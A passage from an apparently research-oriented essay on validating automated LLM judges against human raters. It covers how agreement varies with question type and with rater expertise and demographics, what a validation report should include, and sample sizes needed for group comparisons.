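A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which questions are used. When GPT-4 scored individual answers for Watts and colleagues, its Fleiss' kappa with people (a version of kappa for more than two raters) was 0.37 on health and finance questions but 0.24 on cultural ones. People agreed with each other about equally on both sets, at 0.49 and 0.47. Validating the judge only on health and finance questions would have overstated its reliability on cultural ones.

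### When competence matters more than representation

A validation sample doesn't always need to resemble the public. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), an automated judge read models' decisions about two equally qualified candidates and recorded which one, if either, got the better outcome. One human annotator labelled 720 responses without seeing the judge's labels, and the two sets of labels matched in 98.8% of cases (kappa = 0.978).

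A single careful annotator seems adequate here. If a response offers one candidate the job and rejects the other, the correct label doesn't depend on the reader's age or politics. A second annotator would help catch the first one's mistakes, but a demographically representative panel would add little. The same is true of checking arithmetic or checking whether code passes a test.

This defence covers only how the benchmark's standard is applied. The benchmark treats equal outcomes as the ideal when a question asks about candidates' merit, but Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that some theories of fairness would favour the marginalised candidate instead. The annotator's near-perfect agreement can't show which ideal is right.

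A rater's competence can also depend on background. Only an Odia speaker can judge whether an Odia sentence sounds natural, and a rater unfamiliar with African American Language may mistake its grammar for errors. A doctor can better check the facts in health advice, but people on low incomes may know better whether they could follow it. A validation sample for an automated judge of health advice would therefore need both groups.

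### What to report

Mukherjee and colleagues recommend that developers compare the judge with a held-out rater and with what random shuffling would produce. They advise trusting a panel of judges only if its consensus also passes, and adding human-rated examples if the judge fails. This check would catch judges that agree only with each other, but not a judge that closely matches an unrepresentative pool of raters, because it doesn't test whether the raters are representative.

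A minimum report would therefore start with the number of raters, how the researchers recruited them, their languages and relevant expertise, and any traits, such as age, gender, education or country, that could affect the ratings. It would also include how many people the researchers excluded and why.

Next, it would state how many people rated each item and how many items each person rated. Comparing one rater with the average of the others requires at least three raters per item. Developers should also keep the individual ratings and anonymous rater identifiers. The released health data lack those identifiers, so nobody can use the data to measure how well the raters agreed.

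Finally, it would report how well the judge agrees with each relevant group and how well people within that group agree with each other. If a judge agrees poorly with older raters who also disagree among themselves, the task may be ambiguous for them. But if the older raters agree closely with each other, the judge is probably missing something they share.

Group comparisons need more people than most of these checks used. If a judge agrees with about 80% of the verdicts in each of two groups, measuring the difference in agreement to within 10 percentage points takes about 123 independent ratings per group. But ratings from the same person are not independent. If the judge's successes and failures on one person's ratings have a correlation of 0.1, and each person rates 20 items, each group needs about 357 ratings from 18 people. With that correlation, 11 or 13 people split between two groups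 could not reach that precision however many items each person rated.
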